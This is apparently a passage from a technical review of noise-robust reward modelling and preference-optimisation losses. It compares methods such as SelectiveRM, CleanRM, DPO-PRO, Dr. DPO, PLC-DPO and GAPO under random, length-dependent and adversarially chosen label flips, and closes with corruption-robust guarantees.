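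In experiments with artificially flipped labels, SelectiveRM lowered the mean squared error on unmodified test labels from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. For labels of 0 or 1, this error is the Brier score, which is more informative here than accuracy because it penalises exaggerated confidence. Leaving labels out accounts for much of the gain, since partial transport without the text distances already reached 0.062 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Training on the resulting rewards also improved the policies, raising Qwen2.5-7B's score on the safety test HarmBench from 0.727 to 0.745.

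The best κ in these experiments was about 1 minus the flip rate. By this rule, a developer with clean data should set κ = 1 and leave nothing out. But the developer has to know the flip rate to apply the rule, as with label smoothing and the unbiased correction. If the developer assumes a 10% flip rate but the labels are clean, SelectiveRM leaves out a tenth of the correct data, mostly labels that disagree with the rest. The resulting bias arises in the same way as in the small linear model, but it may be smaller because SelectiveRM also uses the similarity of texts and revises its choice at every step.

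The paper's theorem bounds the error with respect to the true labels only on the examples the method keeps, so it doesn't rule out such a bias. A model could satisfy the bound and still be wrong about every kind of example the method removed.

### When the rare label is right

Besides exaggerating margins, a filter can remove the labels that show an exception to a general rule if the first model hasn't yet learned that exception. Suppose 95,000 comparisons concern ordinary questions, where the more informative answer wins 90% of the time. Another 5,000 concern dangerous requests, where the less informative answer wins 90% of the time. All labels are clean. If the first model has learned only that informative answers usually win, it gives every label for a less informative answer a probability of 14%. These 14,000 labels include 9,500 honest minority choices on ordinary questions and 4,500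 correct judgments about dangerous requests, and the model can't distinguish between the two groups.

A filter that deletes 10% of the data removes a random 10,000 of these 14,000 labels. On dangerous requests, about 1,290 labels for the cautious answer and 500 for the informative one remain, so the preference for caution falls from 90% to 72%. If the filter deletes more than about 12.4% of the data, most of the remaining labels on dangerous requests favour the informative answer. At 14%, only the 500 labels for the informative answer are left, so even a second model that could easily have learned the exception learns to prefer the informative answer. Accuracy on clean labels drops only from 90% to 86%, because dangerous requests are rare. The camera and cocaine examples that Hölder-DPO deleted from HH fit this pattern.

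This failure depends on what the first model learns before the filter starts. If it has learned the exception, the labels for cautious answers look probable and survive. A longer first stage therefore helps with rare but consistent preferences, although a model that trains long enough can also memorise the wrong labels. SelectiveRM explicitly assumes that clean examples are more consistent with similar ones than noisy examples are. It mentions adversaries who imitate clean patterns as a possible problem, but an exception that sits among similar-looking ordinary cases violates the assumption without any adversary.

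Minority opinions raise a harder problem, because a model that doesn't know who is judging can't learn to predict them, however long it trains. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) illustrate noise with two appropriate replies, one offering practical help and the other offering empathy and reassurance. They say that neither quality is universally more important, yet they treat the practical reply as the true preference and a vote for the empathetic one as a deviation from it. A filter built on this definition would be working as intended if it removed the judgments of everyone who values reassurance more. The effect can be large, as Ghafouri and colleagues found when they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their harm ratings.

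### What a few verified labels add

Pan and colleagues accept that noisy labels alone generally can't reveal the error rates, so they set aside 5% of the training data with verified labels. Like SelectiveRM, their method, CleanRM, works with good-or-bad ratings of single answers. A small network estimates two error rates for each example x: μ(x), the chance that a good answer was recorded as bad, and ν(x), the chance of the reverse. CleanRM then converts the recorded label r, which is 0 or 1, into

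(r − ν(x))/(1 − μ(x) − ν(x)).

If both rates are 0.1, a label of 1 becomes 1.125 and a label of 0 becomes −0.125, so the converted label equals the true label on average. The network learns its rates by making these converted labels resemble the verified labels of similar texts, again with optimal transport. The reward model then trains on all the data with the unbiased correction, using a separate pair of rates for each example.

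CleanRM therefore deletes nothing. If the estimated rates on clean data are zero, it reduces to the ordinary loss, with no penalty. If they are too high, it exaggerates preferences, as the unbiased correction does when its assumed flip rate is too high.

In tests with flip rates that varied between examples, Pan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in clean test labels each reward model explained. The figures were:

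| Dataset | Ordinary loss | SelectiveRM | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | less than none | 29% | 34% |
| UltraFeedback | 38% | 46% | 48% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 65% | 77% | 80% |

"Less than none" means the model predicted worse than a constant. SelectiveRM had no verified labels, so the comparison favours CleanRM. However, on every dataset CleanRM also explained more than the eight other methods that had access to verified labels. The separate rates were essential, because the HelpSteer figure fell from 34% to 10% with a single rate for all examples.

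Verified labels can separate error from disagreement only if the verification preserves the disagreement. Pan and colleagues suggest obtaining them through expert audits or repeated annotation. Suppose 70% of careful annotators prefer one answer. If each verified label is the judgment of one randomly chosen careful annotator, the verified labels will also split 70 to 30, and CleanRM should estimate an error rate of zero. If the developer instead records the majority verdict of several annotators, every verified label will favour the same answer. CleanRM will then estimate that 30% of the ordinary labels are wrong, and its correction will remove the minority's view from the reward model.

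## How much accuracy have robust losses cost on clean preference data?

When researchers train the same losses with and without added label noise, mildly robust settings usually score within a point or two of the ordinary loss on the data without added noise. Strongly robust settings tend to lose more, and a few robust methods do much better than DPO. But most of these comparisons rest on one training run per loss, and retraining plain DPO with another random seed can change its score by as much as the apparent drop from using a robust loss. The theory assumes that clean data has no errors, while in these experiments "clean" means only that the experimenters added none, so any errors already in the dataset remain.

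### DPO-PRO and Dr. DPO

Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback, a large collection of prompts with rated answers. DPO-PRO trains against the worst preference probability within a radius ρ of an estimated one. The researchers took the preference probabilities from a reward model, Eurus-7B, so "no noise" means that the training signal follows that model exactly. They trained Phi-3-mini, a small language model, for one epoch with each loss, and GPT-4o-mini compared its answers with the dataset's preferred answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

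| Loss | No noise | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

Without noise, DPO-PRO falls further behind DPO as the radius grows, from 0.5 points to 3.4. This is expected, because at ρ = 0.1 the loss treats every preference between 0.35 and 0.65 as a tie. If the test set was UltraFeedback's standard one of 2,000 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so only the largest of these differences is clearly more than sampling error. When a reward model judged the answers, DPO-PRO scored 32.6% at the smallest radius and 27.2% at the largest, against 29.8% for DPO. The smallest radius may therefore not hurt performance on clean data.

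DPO-PRO also gave little protection against flipped labels. At 30% flips, it did worse than DPO at every radius with both judges, although Kim and colleagues write that it outperforms the baselines at all noise levels on the reward-model measures. It did better than DPO only at 60% flips, where most labels are wrong, because it learned less from them. If q is the original probability that the first answer is better, the training probability at 60% flips is 0.6 − 0.2q, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and on the opposite side of one half from q. At ρ = 0.1, all of these probabilities become ties, so the loss has its minimum at the starting model.

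The result for Dr. DPO is hard to interpret. In the appendix, Dr. DPO's formula has the opposite sign inside the exponential, which would give badly fitted pairs more weight instead of less. Kim and colleagues also trained with two comparisons per batch, so if the code averaged within each batch, even the correct formula could only shift weight between the two.

The second experiment is a public health task. A charity in India can make a limited number of phone calls to mothers each week, and the language model has to write a reward function that directs the calls to a group named in the prompt, such as young mothers with low incomes. GPT-4o-mini compared each pair of reward functions ten times by their simulated effects, which gave 9,500 training pairs for 190 prompts. The base model was Llama 3 8B, and DPO-PRO used ρ = 0.1.

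| Loss | No noise | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 40.0% | 54.8% |
| DPO-PRO | 35.3% | 63.9% |

Robustness appears to lower scores on clean data by 15 to 20 points here, far more than in the UltraFeedback test, but the measurement seems unstable. Both robust methods scored much higher after 30% of the labels were flipped. Random flips add no information about which reward function is better, so they shouldn't raise a score from 35.3% to 63.9%. Kim and colleagues don't give the number of test cases. With 100 of them, the standard error of that rise would be about 7 points, which is too small to explain it, so the training itself would have to vary a lot between runs. With 20, the standard error would be about 15 points, and chance could explain much of the rise. In either case, the scores on clean data could be off by more than 15 points.

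### Rankings of four answers

Wu and colleagues used UltraFeedback's original ratings, which rank four answers to each prompt. They compared DPO, which learns from one pair per prompt, with ordinary and robust versions of the listwise loss, which learns from the full ranking. They also included TV-DR-DPO and KLDPO, two pairwise methods that train against a worst-case reweighting of the dataset.

The measure is Kendall's τ, the share of answer pairs that the model orders correctly minus the share that it orders wrongly. A τ of 0.362 therefore means that about 68% of pairs are in the right order. Wu and colleagues corrupted the training rankings in two ways. Near-tie corruption swaps the two neighbouring answers with the closest ratings, and top-rank corruption moves a lower-ranked answer to first place. The test rankings were always the original ones. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

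| Loss | Clean | Near-tie, 40% of rankings | Top-rank, 40% | Top-rank, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.316 | 0.291 | 0.302 | 0.039 |
| TV-DR-DPO | 0.338 | 0.319 | 0.282 | −0.056 |
| KLDPO | 0.331 | 0.318 | 0.296 | −0.016 |
| Listwise | 0.362 | 0.348 | 0.321 | 0.103 |
| Robust listwise, ρ = 0.05 | 0.347 | 0.356 | 0.329 | 0.146 |
| Robust listwise, ρ = 0.10 | 0.340 | 0.333 | 0.293 | 0.076 |

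On clean rankings, the robust listwise loss lowered τ by 0.015 or 0.022, depending on ρ, which is about one percentage point of pairwise accuracy. The drop was similar or smaller for three other models. With Qwen3-0.6B, τ fell from 0.288 to 0.276 at ρ = 0.05 and to 0.284 at ρ = 0.10. With Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.390 to 0.380 and 0.376, and with Qwen2.5-0.5B it stayed at about 0.25. Averaged over the four models, the drop was 0.010 at either setting, or half a percentage point of pairwise accuracy. The robust version did not score higher in any of the eight comparisons, and that consistency is better evidence of a small real drop than any single difference.

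The individual differences are not reliable. Wu and colleagues report a τ of 0.284 for Qwen3-0.6B with ρ = 0.10 and clean labels, but 0.261 for the same setting in a sweep over ρ. That gap is more than twice the average drop in τ. The other percentages in the sweep are all multiples of 1/300, which suggests a test set of 300 prompts and a standard error for τ of roughly 0.03. Large values of ρ are clearly harmful on clean data, however. In the sweep, τ was 0.291 with the ordinary loss, 0.268 at ρ = 0.2, 0.210 at 0.3 and 0.126 at 0.5.

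The two robust pairwise losses beat DPO on clean labels with the 8B model, but with the 0.6B model they scored 0.282 and 0.277 against DPO's 0.298. Wu and colleagues had chosen the robust losses' settings on the small model with noisy labels. In a later sweep on clean labels, the same settings were again the best of the five tested for each method, so tuning on noisy labels had not put the robust losses at a disadvantage. KLDPO's best setting was also the mildest one tested, so an even milder one might have matched DPO.

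The robust loss did not lower accuracy on RewardBench, an external test of how often a model prefers the better of two answers in chat, safety and reasoning. After training on clean rankings, the 0.6B model scored 61.2 with the ordinary listwise loss and 62.6 with the robust one at ρ = 0.05. The 8B model scored 62.0 with both.

The benefit under corruption was also small unless every ranking was corrupted. At ρ = 0.05, the robust listwise loss gained 0.008 when 40% of the 8B model's training rankings had a wrong winner and 0.043 when all of them did. At ρ = 0.10, it lost in both cases. Whether a loss used one pair or the whole ranking mattered more than whether it was robust. If the promoted answer is chosen at random from the lower three, a corrupted ranking still has on average two thirds of its pairs in the right order, and the listwise loss can use those. TV-DR-DPO and KLDPO did worst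 when every ranking had a wrong winner, as expected, since they give extra weight to badly fitted pairs.

### Methods that filter, smooth or reverse labels

*PLC-DPO* has the widest comparison on data without added noise. It reports how often a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored each method's answers above those of DPO trained on the same data, so 50% means no difference. On UltraFeedback, the win rate averaged over seven benchmarks and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters was 60.7% for PLC-DPO, 59.6% for ROPO, 50.2% for Dr. DPO and 48.0% for RE-PO. Label smoothing appears only in a separate comparison with Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, where it lost to DPO in 18 of 21 tests and had an average win rate of 46.1%.

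The paper also has a baseline called "rDPO", with 45.4% on UltraFeedback. For this baseline it cites a method that penalises length, not the unbiased correction of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, which is often called rDPO too, so it is safer not to count the figure as evidence about that correction.

PLC-DPO's lead over DPO almost disappears on two other datasets that *PLC-DPO* describes as comparatively clean. Its win rate, averaged over all the tests on each dataset, was 50.6% on Nectar-60k and 50.2% on ORPO-mix-40k. Qwen2.5-7B was then retrained on both datasets with flipped labels. The figures below are averages over three benchmarks, and the comparison is always with DPO trained on the same corrupted data.

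| Training data | PLC-DPO | Dr. DPO | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, clean | 50.0 | 46.2 | 46.0 |
| Nectar, 20% flips | 56.5 | 51.8 | 49.4 |
| Nectar, 30% flips | 72.3 | 54.3 | 55.1 |
| ORPO-mix, clean | 50.9 | 50.8 | 49.2 |
| ORPO-mix, 20% flips | 60.5 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| ORPO-mix, 30% flips | 69.5 | 51.9 | 49.8 |

This is the best evidence so far that a method can protect against random flips without doing worse on clean data, at least when a judge measures answer quality. ROPO protected about as well as PLC-DPO at 30% flips, but it lost badly to DPO on clean Nectar. It also lost on HH-Golden, a version of the HH data with rewritten preferred answers, where it won only 39.0% of comparisons and PLC-DPO won 74.3%. How much a filter hurts results on one clean dataset is therefore a poor guide to how much it will hurt them on another.

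### Bounded and symmetric losses

Fujisawa and colleagues also tested Hölder-DPO on HH-Golden, which they call Golden HH. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-2 at five flip rates from 0 to 40%, with ten random seeds for each, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with the preferred ones in the dataset. They describe Hölder-DPO as consistently better than all the baselines for both models, but report the win rates only in graphs.

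This dataset is a favourable test for a bounded loss because GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers, so the better answer should nearly always be the one preferred. Hölder-DPO's default setting pushes every margin towards infinity, which does little harm if the true margins are already very large. The default is also a symmetric loss, so the result is somewhat relevant to SymPO, the symmetric version of DPO that Nishimori and colleagues tested on handwritten digits and on language models. The result doesn't show how either method would do on clean data with many pairs of answers close in quality. Fujisawa and colleagues themselves expect simpler losses to work better when the labels are clean.

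The film-review experiment can't measure a cost on clean data, because at least 10% of the preference labels were flipped in every run. GPT2-large was trained on 10,000 comparisons to write positive continuations of reviews, and a sentiment model scored the results. Hölder-DPO scored highest at every flip rate, and its score fell only slightly as the rate rose. The effect of the setting γ fits the theory. With 40% of the labels flipped, the average score was 0.898 at γ = 1, which recovers the right margins on clean data, and 0.942 at γ = 2, which tolerates random flips but doesn't recover those margins.

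The Hölder-DPO experiments tested larger models only with 40% of the labels flipped, on a multilingual dialogue dataset. Hölder-DPO won 63.1% of comparisons when used to train Ministral-8B and 64.7% when used to train NeMo-12B, while DPO won 58.0% and 60.2%. The unbiased correction won 57.4% and 59.9%, slightly less than DPO, although its theory covers this kind of random flip.

Earlier work on image classification found that bounded losses can do badly even when most labels are correct. If a network gives the labelled class a probability of p, the gradient of the log loss with respect to that class's logit has size 1 − p. For the mean absolute error, which is bounded and symmetric, the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), so each image's weight relative to the log loss is proportional to p. With 100 classes, p starts at about 0.01. Images that the network has begun to recognise then dominate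 training, and it may never learn the harder ones, a problem called underfitting.

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, responded with the loss (1 − p^q)/q. Its relative weight is p^q, so setting q = 0.7 raises the starting weight from 1% to 4%. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes the log loss. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, combined two kinds of robust loss so that each compensated for the other's underfitting.

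This problem should be much milder for preference data. With two answers and a DPO model that starts at a margin of zero, p is 0.5 for every pair, so all pairs start with equal weight. Underfitting can still appear later in training. Once the model has learned a general rule that gives an exception a margin of −3, the sigmoid loss gives that exception only 5% of the weight it would have under the log loss. Dr. DPO gives pairs the same relative weights as Zhang and Sabuncu's loss with q = 1/β′.

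### The differences side by side

The next table lists the results without added noise. Kim and colleagues measure win rates against the dataset's preferred answers, while *PLC-DPO* measures them against DPO itself, so the sizes of their differences aren't directly comparable.

| Robust loss | Source and model | Measure | Ordinary loss | Robust loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | Kim and colleagues, Phi-3-mini | Win rate | 43.8% | 43.2% | −0.5 |
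| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | Same | Win rate | 43.8% | 40.3% | −3.4 |
| Dr. DPO | Same | Win rate | 43.8% | 44.9% | +1.1 |
| DPO-PRO, health task | Same source, Llama 3 8B | Win rate | 55.0% | 35.3% | −19.7 |
| Dr. DPO, health task | Same | Win rate | 55.0% | 40.0% | −15.0 |
| Listwise, ρ = 0.05 | Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B | τ | 0.288 | 0.276 | −0.012 |
| Listwise, ρ = 0.05 | Same source, Qwen3-8B | τ | 0.362 | 0.347 | −0.015 |
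| TV-DR-DPO | Same source, Qwen3-0.6B | τ | 0.298 | 0.282 | −0.016 |
| TV-DR-DPO | Same source, Qwen3-8B | τ | 0.316 | 0.338 | +0.022 |
| Label smoothing | *PLC-DPO*, three models | Win rate against DPO | 50% | 46.1% | −3.9 |
| Dr. DPO | Same source, three larger models | Win rate against DPO | 50% | 50.2% | +0.2 |
| RE-PO | Same | Win rate against DPO | 50% | 48.0% | −2.0 |
| ROPO | Same | Win rate against DPO | 50% | 59.6% | +9.6 |
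| PLC-DPO | Same | Win rate against DPO | 50% | 60.7% | +10.7 |

Repeated runs in *PLC-DPO* help show how large a difference must be to be meaningful. Three DPO models, trained on unmodified UltraFeedback with different seeds, averaged 47.6%, 46.9% and 41.3% against one fixed DPO model on three benchmarks. Plain DPO models can therefore lose to another plain DPO model by as much as label smoothing did. The gains of PLC-DPO and ROPO are less likely to be due to chance, because these methods averaged between 54.8% and 66.3% over three seeds on the same benchmarks.

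On the benchmark with the most prompts, the standard deviation between DPO runs was 3.1 points. If that rough figure is right, measuring a one-point difference with a standard error of half a point would take about 77 runs of each loss. Nobody has done close to that many. The drop in efficiency that classical theory predicts is also too small to see in such tests. A loss with 83% efficiency wastes about a sixth of the comparisons, but even that would hardly show in a win rate that varies this much between runs.

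### Why a robust loss can do better on clean data

Mislabelled pairs in the original dataset are the obvious explanation for a gain without added noise. *PLC-DPO* reports that scores from Skywork-Reward-V2 contradicted 22.9% of the labels on 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs. The method's estimate of which labels were wrong predicted these contradictions fairly well, rating a contradicted label as more likely to be wrong than an uncontradicted one 78% of the time. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, most of the gain came from the step that reverses labels. Without it, the average win rate on four benchmarks fell from 59.0% to 51.6%.

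But Skywork-Reward-V2 also judged the trained models, so a method that reverses labels that conflict with its scores will tend to be rated higher whether or not those labels were wrong. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged Qwen2.5-7B's answers instead, PLC-DPO's win rate fell from 76.9% to 61.3% on the 80-prompt Vicuna benchmark, and from 61.4% to 56.8% on AlpacaEval 2, where Claude judged only 200 prompts. Some of the gain therefore seems to reflect agreement with Skywork-Reward-V2, though probably not all of it.

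A robust loss can also help when no label is wrong, by keeping the model from becoming overconfident. Wu and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the model wrote new answers during training and Eurus-7B ranked them. Eurus-7B also judged the result, so by that measure the rankings contained no errors. With four answers per prompt, the 8B model beat its starting version on 65.6% of prompts with the ordinary loss, 65.2% at ρ = 0.02, 71.9% at 0.05 and 68.4% at 0.10. If the gain at 0.05 is real, it can't come from resisting bad labels. (The percentages fit a test set of 256 prompts, which makes the standard error of the difference about 4 points, so it may not be real.)

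PLC-DPO's 74.3% on HH-Golden also seems to come more from regularisation than from error correction, because few labels there should be wrong. The baseline may have been unusually easy to improve, since all methods in *PLC-DPO* used β = 0.01, which ties the policy only weakly to the reference model. At that setting, a margin of 3 requires the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities to change by 300, compared with 30 at the β = 0.1 that Fujisawa and colleagues used. A loss that restrains margins can compensate for a β that is too small, but raising β in plain DPO might have the same effect.

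None of the comparisons settles this, because researchers tried more settings for the robust methods than for DPO. Kim and colleagues tried three radii for DPO-PRO and kept DPO's other settings fixed. *PLC-DPO* compared three presets of its method and ran 24 more variations, all against DPO at a single β and learning rate. A robust loss's lead on clean data could therefore come from tuning alone, and ruling that out would require tuning β, the learning rate and the length of training just as carefully for DPO.

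## Do robust losses hold when the errors are systematic or deliberate?

Most experiments on robust losses flip labels at random, whereas a breakdown point is defined for the worst labels an adversary could choose. Random flips are the easiest errors to withstand, and ordinary training already tolerates many of them. In one experiment with systematic errors, where the flips depended on answer length, Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO. The main proofs for deliberate corruption cover only linear reward models.

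### How much random noise ordinary training tolerates

*Beyond Binary Preferences* tested reward models trained on graded judgments, from −3 (the first answer is much worse) to +3 (much better). Its loss extends the log loss to seven grades and has no special protection against wrong labels. The researchers replaced some of the training labels in HelpSteer2 with grades drawn uniformly at random, trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data, and measured accuracy on two external tests.

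| Labels replaced | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

Replacing half of the labels with random grades reverses only about 21% of the preferences and turns another 7% into ties, because a random grade falls on the wrong side of zero three times in seven. Even so, a model that loses 9 points on RewardBench and 2.5 on RM-Bench under such noise still works fairly well. Accuracy fell much more on hard chat questions (from 0.728 to 0.636) than on safety questions (from 0.897 to 0.878).

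The same experiment included what the paper calls systematic noise, which moves a label up or down by one grade with equal probability. With every label shifted this way, the model scored 0.846 on RewardBench. But these shifts favor neither direction and never reverse a preference, so the result is little evidence about annotators with consistent biases, such as those who overrate long answers.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, explain why random flips do so little harm when preferences are clear. They study DPO and related losses after a limited number of training steps. In their model, the network represents each prompt as a point on a sphere with d dimensions. The prompts form two groups that call for opposite answers, and γ measures how tightly each group clusters around its centre. If the groups are far enough apart, the share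 of new cases that the trained model gets wrong is, with high probability, at most a constant times

exp(−dγ²/[5(2 + γ)]).

The flip rate ε doesn't appear in this bound. It matters only through a condition: ε must stay below one half by a gap of order

((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N/N),

where N is the number of comparisons. If the hidden constant is 1 and N is 10,000, the bound holds up to a flip rate of about 41% for γ = 1 and about 23% for γ = 0.25. For loosely clustered data, the required N grows at least like 1/[γ²(1 − 2ε)²], up to logarithmic factors. The dependence on ε is the same as in the earlier calculation for close pairs.

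Im and Li found the same pattern when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements about AI behaviour. The model's representations separate statements about willingness to make acausal trades well, and accuracy on these held up to higher flip rates than on statements about a desire to remove safety precautions. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated both sets better and tolerated more noise, while a smaller model tolerated less. Noise tolerance therefore depends on both the model and the data. It applies only to which answer the model ranks higher, since random flips still shrink the margins between answers.

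Im and Li remark that if every comparison has its own flip probability, their theorem should apply with the average. This holds only if the flip probability is unrelated to the text. Suppose the centres of the two groups are 60 degrees apart and 20% of all labels are flipped. If the flips are spread evenly, DPO's first training steps put both centres on the correct side of the boundary. If one group has no flips and 40% of the other's labels are flipped, the first steps put the second group's centre on the wrong side, although most of its labels are correct. Longer training would correct this, because the model can fit the two groups separately, but the theorem covers only short training. Im and Li expect a higher error when a limited number of contaminated labels are arranged in the worst way, but they prove no bound for that case.

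### When the flips follow answer length

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random flips with flips that depend on length. They trained Pythia-2.8B on the HH data and, in the length-dependent condition, chose the flipped pairs so that shorter answers appeared better. The table gives the test accuracy of the trained models' implied rewards. GAPO is the method the paper introduces.

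| Method | No flips | Random, 20% | Random, 40% | Length, 10% | Length, 20% | Length, 30% | Length, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 62.9 | 57.0 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |
| GAPO | 66.8 | 64.9 | 59.8 | 63.3 | 58.3 | 56.6 | 52.0 |

Dr. DPO beat DPO at every rate of random flips. With length-dependent flips, it was 10 points ahead when 10% of labels were flipped, but 5 to 7 points behind at higher rates. Differences of a few points may be chance, because each figure appears to come from one run and DPO's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 54.3% even as the flip rate doubled. But Dr. DPO trailed at all three higher rates, by a growing amount.

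A small calculation suggests why the collapse comes between 10% and 20%. Suppose the better of two answers wins 65% of the honest labels, roughly the accuracy these models reach, and the longer answer is better in half of the pairs. Suppose also that only labels favouring the longer answer are flipped. If 10% of all labels are flipped, the longer answer loses a fifth of its labels, but it still wins 52% of the time when it is better. If 20% are flipped, it wins only 39% of the time when it is better. The shorter answer then wins most labels whether or not it is better, so a model that always prefers the shorter answer fits the data well but scores 50% on clean labels. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the better answer would still win 59% of the time.

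When the corrupted labels consistently favour shorter answers, they no longer look like outliers. Once the model has learned to prefer shorter answers, the labels it fits worst are the uncorrupted ones that favour longer answers, so Dr. DPO gives them less weight.

A linear model with one weight for length and one for quality shows the effect. At 20% flips, the log loss converges to a length weight of 0.89 and a quality weight of 0.44, so a longer answer can still win if the difference in quality is a little over twice the usual one. With the default Dr. DPO loss, the quality weight levels off near 0.48 while the length weight grows without limit, so eventually no difference in quality is large enough for the longer answer to win. Cho and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their numbers. A model that always chose the shorter answer would match Dr. DPO's 44.9% if longer answers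 won 55% of the test pairs.

This also qualifies advice from Im and Li, who suggest a noise-aware method such as Dr. DPO when a model separates the preferences poorly. That is reasonable for random flips, but if the errors share a pattern, poor separation makes the pattern easier to learn than the true preference, and a redescending loss can then reinforce the pattern.

GAPO instead weights each pair by how far its margin falls when the model's parameters are moved a small distance in the direction that most reduces the batch's average margin. Pairs with larger falls get less weight. After training with 20% random flips, 30.1% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs were flipped, compared with 16.9% in the highest-weighted fifth. About 70% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth were therefore correct, and Cho and colleagues caution against treating the weight as a noise detector.

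It's not clear that this signal accounts for GAPO's better results under length-dependent flips. GAPO also divides the log-probability of each answer by its length, which DPO and Dr. DPO don't do, and that alone could weaken a length bias. SimPO, which has the same length correction, would have been the natural control, but this comparison doesn't include it. In a separate comparison on UltraFeedback with Mistral-7B, random flips at 20% lowered GAPO's score from 35.7 to 27.8 and SimPO's from 32.1 to 25.1, so GAPO's lead was no larger with the noise than without it. At 40% length-dependent flips, GAPO did no better than plain DPO.

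### Errors in part of an answer

A preference label covers a whole answer, but the winning answer may contain a false statement and the losing one a sound argument. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, argue that robust losses should therefore weight individual tokens, the words or word fragments from which a language model builds its answers. (Under the Bradley-Terry model, such a label isn't wrong as long as the better answer won overall. The difficulty is to work out which parts of the answer deserve the credit.)

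The DPO margin is a sum over tokens, so it's easy to weight them separately. PORT pools the probabilities that the model gives to all tokens in a batch and ranks them from 0 to 1. At each position t, it compares the rank A of the token in the answer marked as better with the rank B of the token in the other answer, and multiplies that position's contribution to the margin by

1.5 · exp(−0.3(B − A)).

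PORT gives a position less weight if the model assigns the losing answer's token a much higher probability than the winning answer's. The weights range only from 1.11 to 2.02, so even the least trusted position keeps more than half the weight of the most trusted one. A label that strongly contradicts the model also continues to influence training, which means PORT isn't redescending. Since the weights average about 1.5, part of PORT's effect should resemble that of DPO with β raised from 0.1 to 0.15, but Zhu and colleagues don't report results for that setting. PORT also pairs tokens by position, although the tenth word of one answer may be unrelated to the tenth word of the other.

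Although the motivation concerns parts of answers, Zhu and colleagues reversed the labels of whole pairs in their experiments, either at random or with a higher probability for close pairs. Labels reversed in the second way follow a Bradley-Terry model with rescaled rewards, so they count as clean data by the definitions used here. With 30% random flips on AlpacaFarm, a dataset for testing preference methods, LLaMA2-7B trained with PORT beat its starting version in 67.6% of GPT-4's comparisons. The figure was 56.8% for DPO, 60.5% for label smoothing, 61.6% for Dr. DPO and 62.1% for the unbiased correction. PORT's standard deviation over three seeds was 1.8 points, so its lead is probably real. With Qwen3-4B, PORT won 53.6%, about the same as the 53.8% for SamS, a method that selects which comparisons to train on.

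The evidence on safety is weaker. After training on HH with 40% of the preference labels flipped at random, 53% of PORT's answers to harmful prompts were safe, against 48% for Dr. DPO and 38% for DPO. With 100 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points. The measure also counts irrelevant answers as safe, such as PORT's rambling account of Mother's Day in response to a violent request.

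### Guarantees against an attacker

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) proves guarantees against an attacker who reads the whole dataset and then alters up to a share ε of the comparisons, changing the labels, the features of the answers or both. The paper calls this Huber contamination, but it is a stronger threat because the attacker can pick out the most informative comparisons. In Huber's model, the bad observations replace a random part of the data.

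Their method for well-covered data works in four steps:

1. Estimate how the feature differences vary, in a way that resists corruption, and discard comparisons with extreme features.
2. Fit a linear reward model to the share 1 − ε of the remaining comparisons that it can explain best.
3. Alternate between choosing that subset and refitting the model until the likelihood stops improving.
4. Train a policy on the estimated rewards with a reinforcement learning method that also tolerates corrupted data.

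Steps 2 and 3 are a trimmed version of maximum likelihood. Step 1 is necessary because the alternating procedure can fail if the attacker has planted extreme features, which also make the log loss fragile.

The guarantee limits how much worse the resulting policy can be than the best one. The limit depends on coverage, or how well the comparisons represent the choices that matter. Uniform coverage requires the feature differences to vary by at least some amount ξ in every direction. The weaker conditions roughly require good coverage only of what a good policy would do.

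| Coverage | Growth of the bound with ε | Reduction when ε falls from 10% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | ε · exp(√log(1/ε)) | 5.3-fold |
| Generalised coverage ratio | √ε | 3.2-fold |
| Low relative condition number | ε^(1/4) | 1.8-fold |

No method can guarantee that the lost reward shrinks faster than linearly in ε, the fraction of corrupted labels. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, cite earlier work showing that linear growth in ε is optimal for related problems with uniform coverage, and a simple argument gives the same limit for preferences. Suppose an answer truly wins either 55% or 45% of its comparisons. By altering 5% of the labels, an attacker can produce an even split in both cases. No method can tell the cases apart from the labels, so whichever answer it picks, it gives up a reward of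 0.20 in one of them. For small ε, this unavoidable loss is about 4ε.

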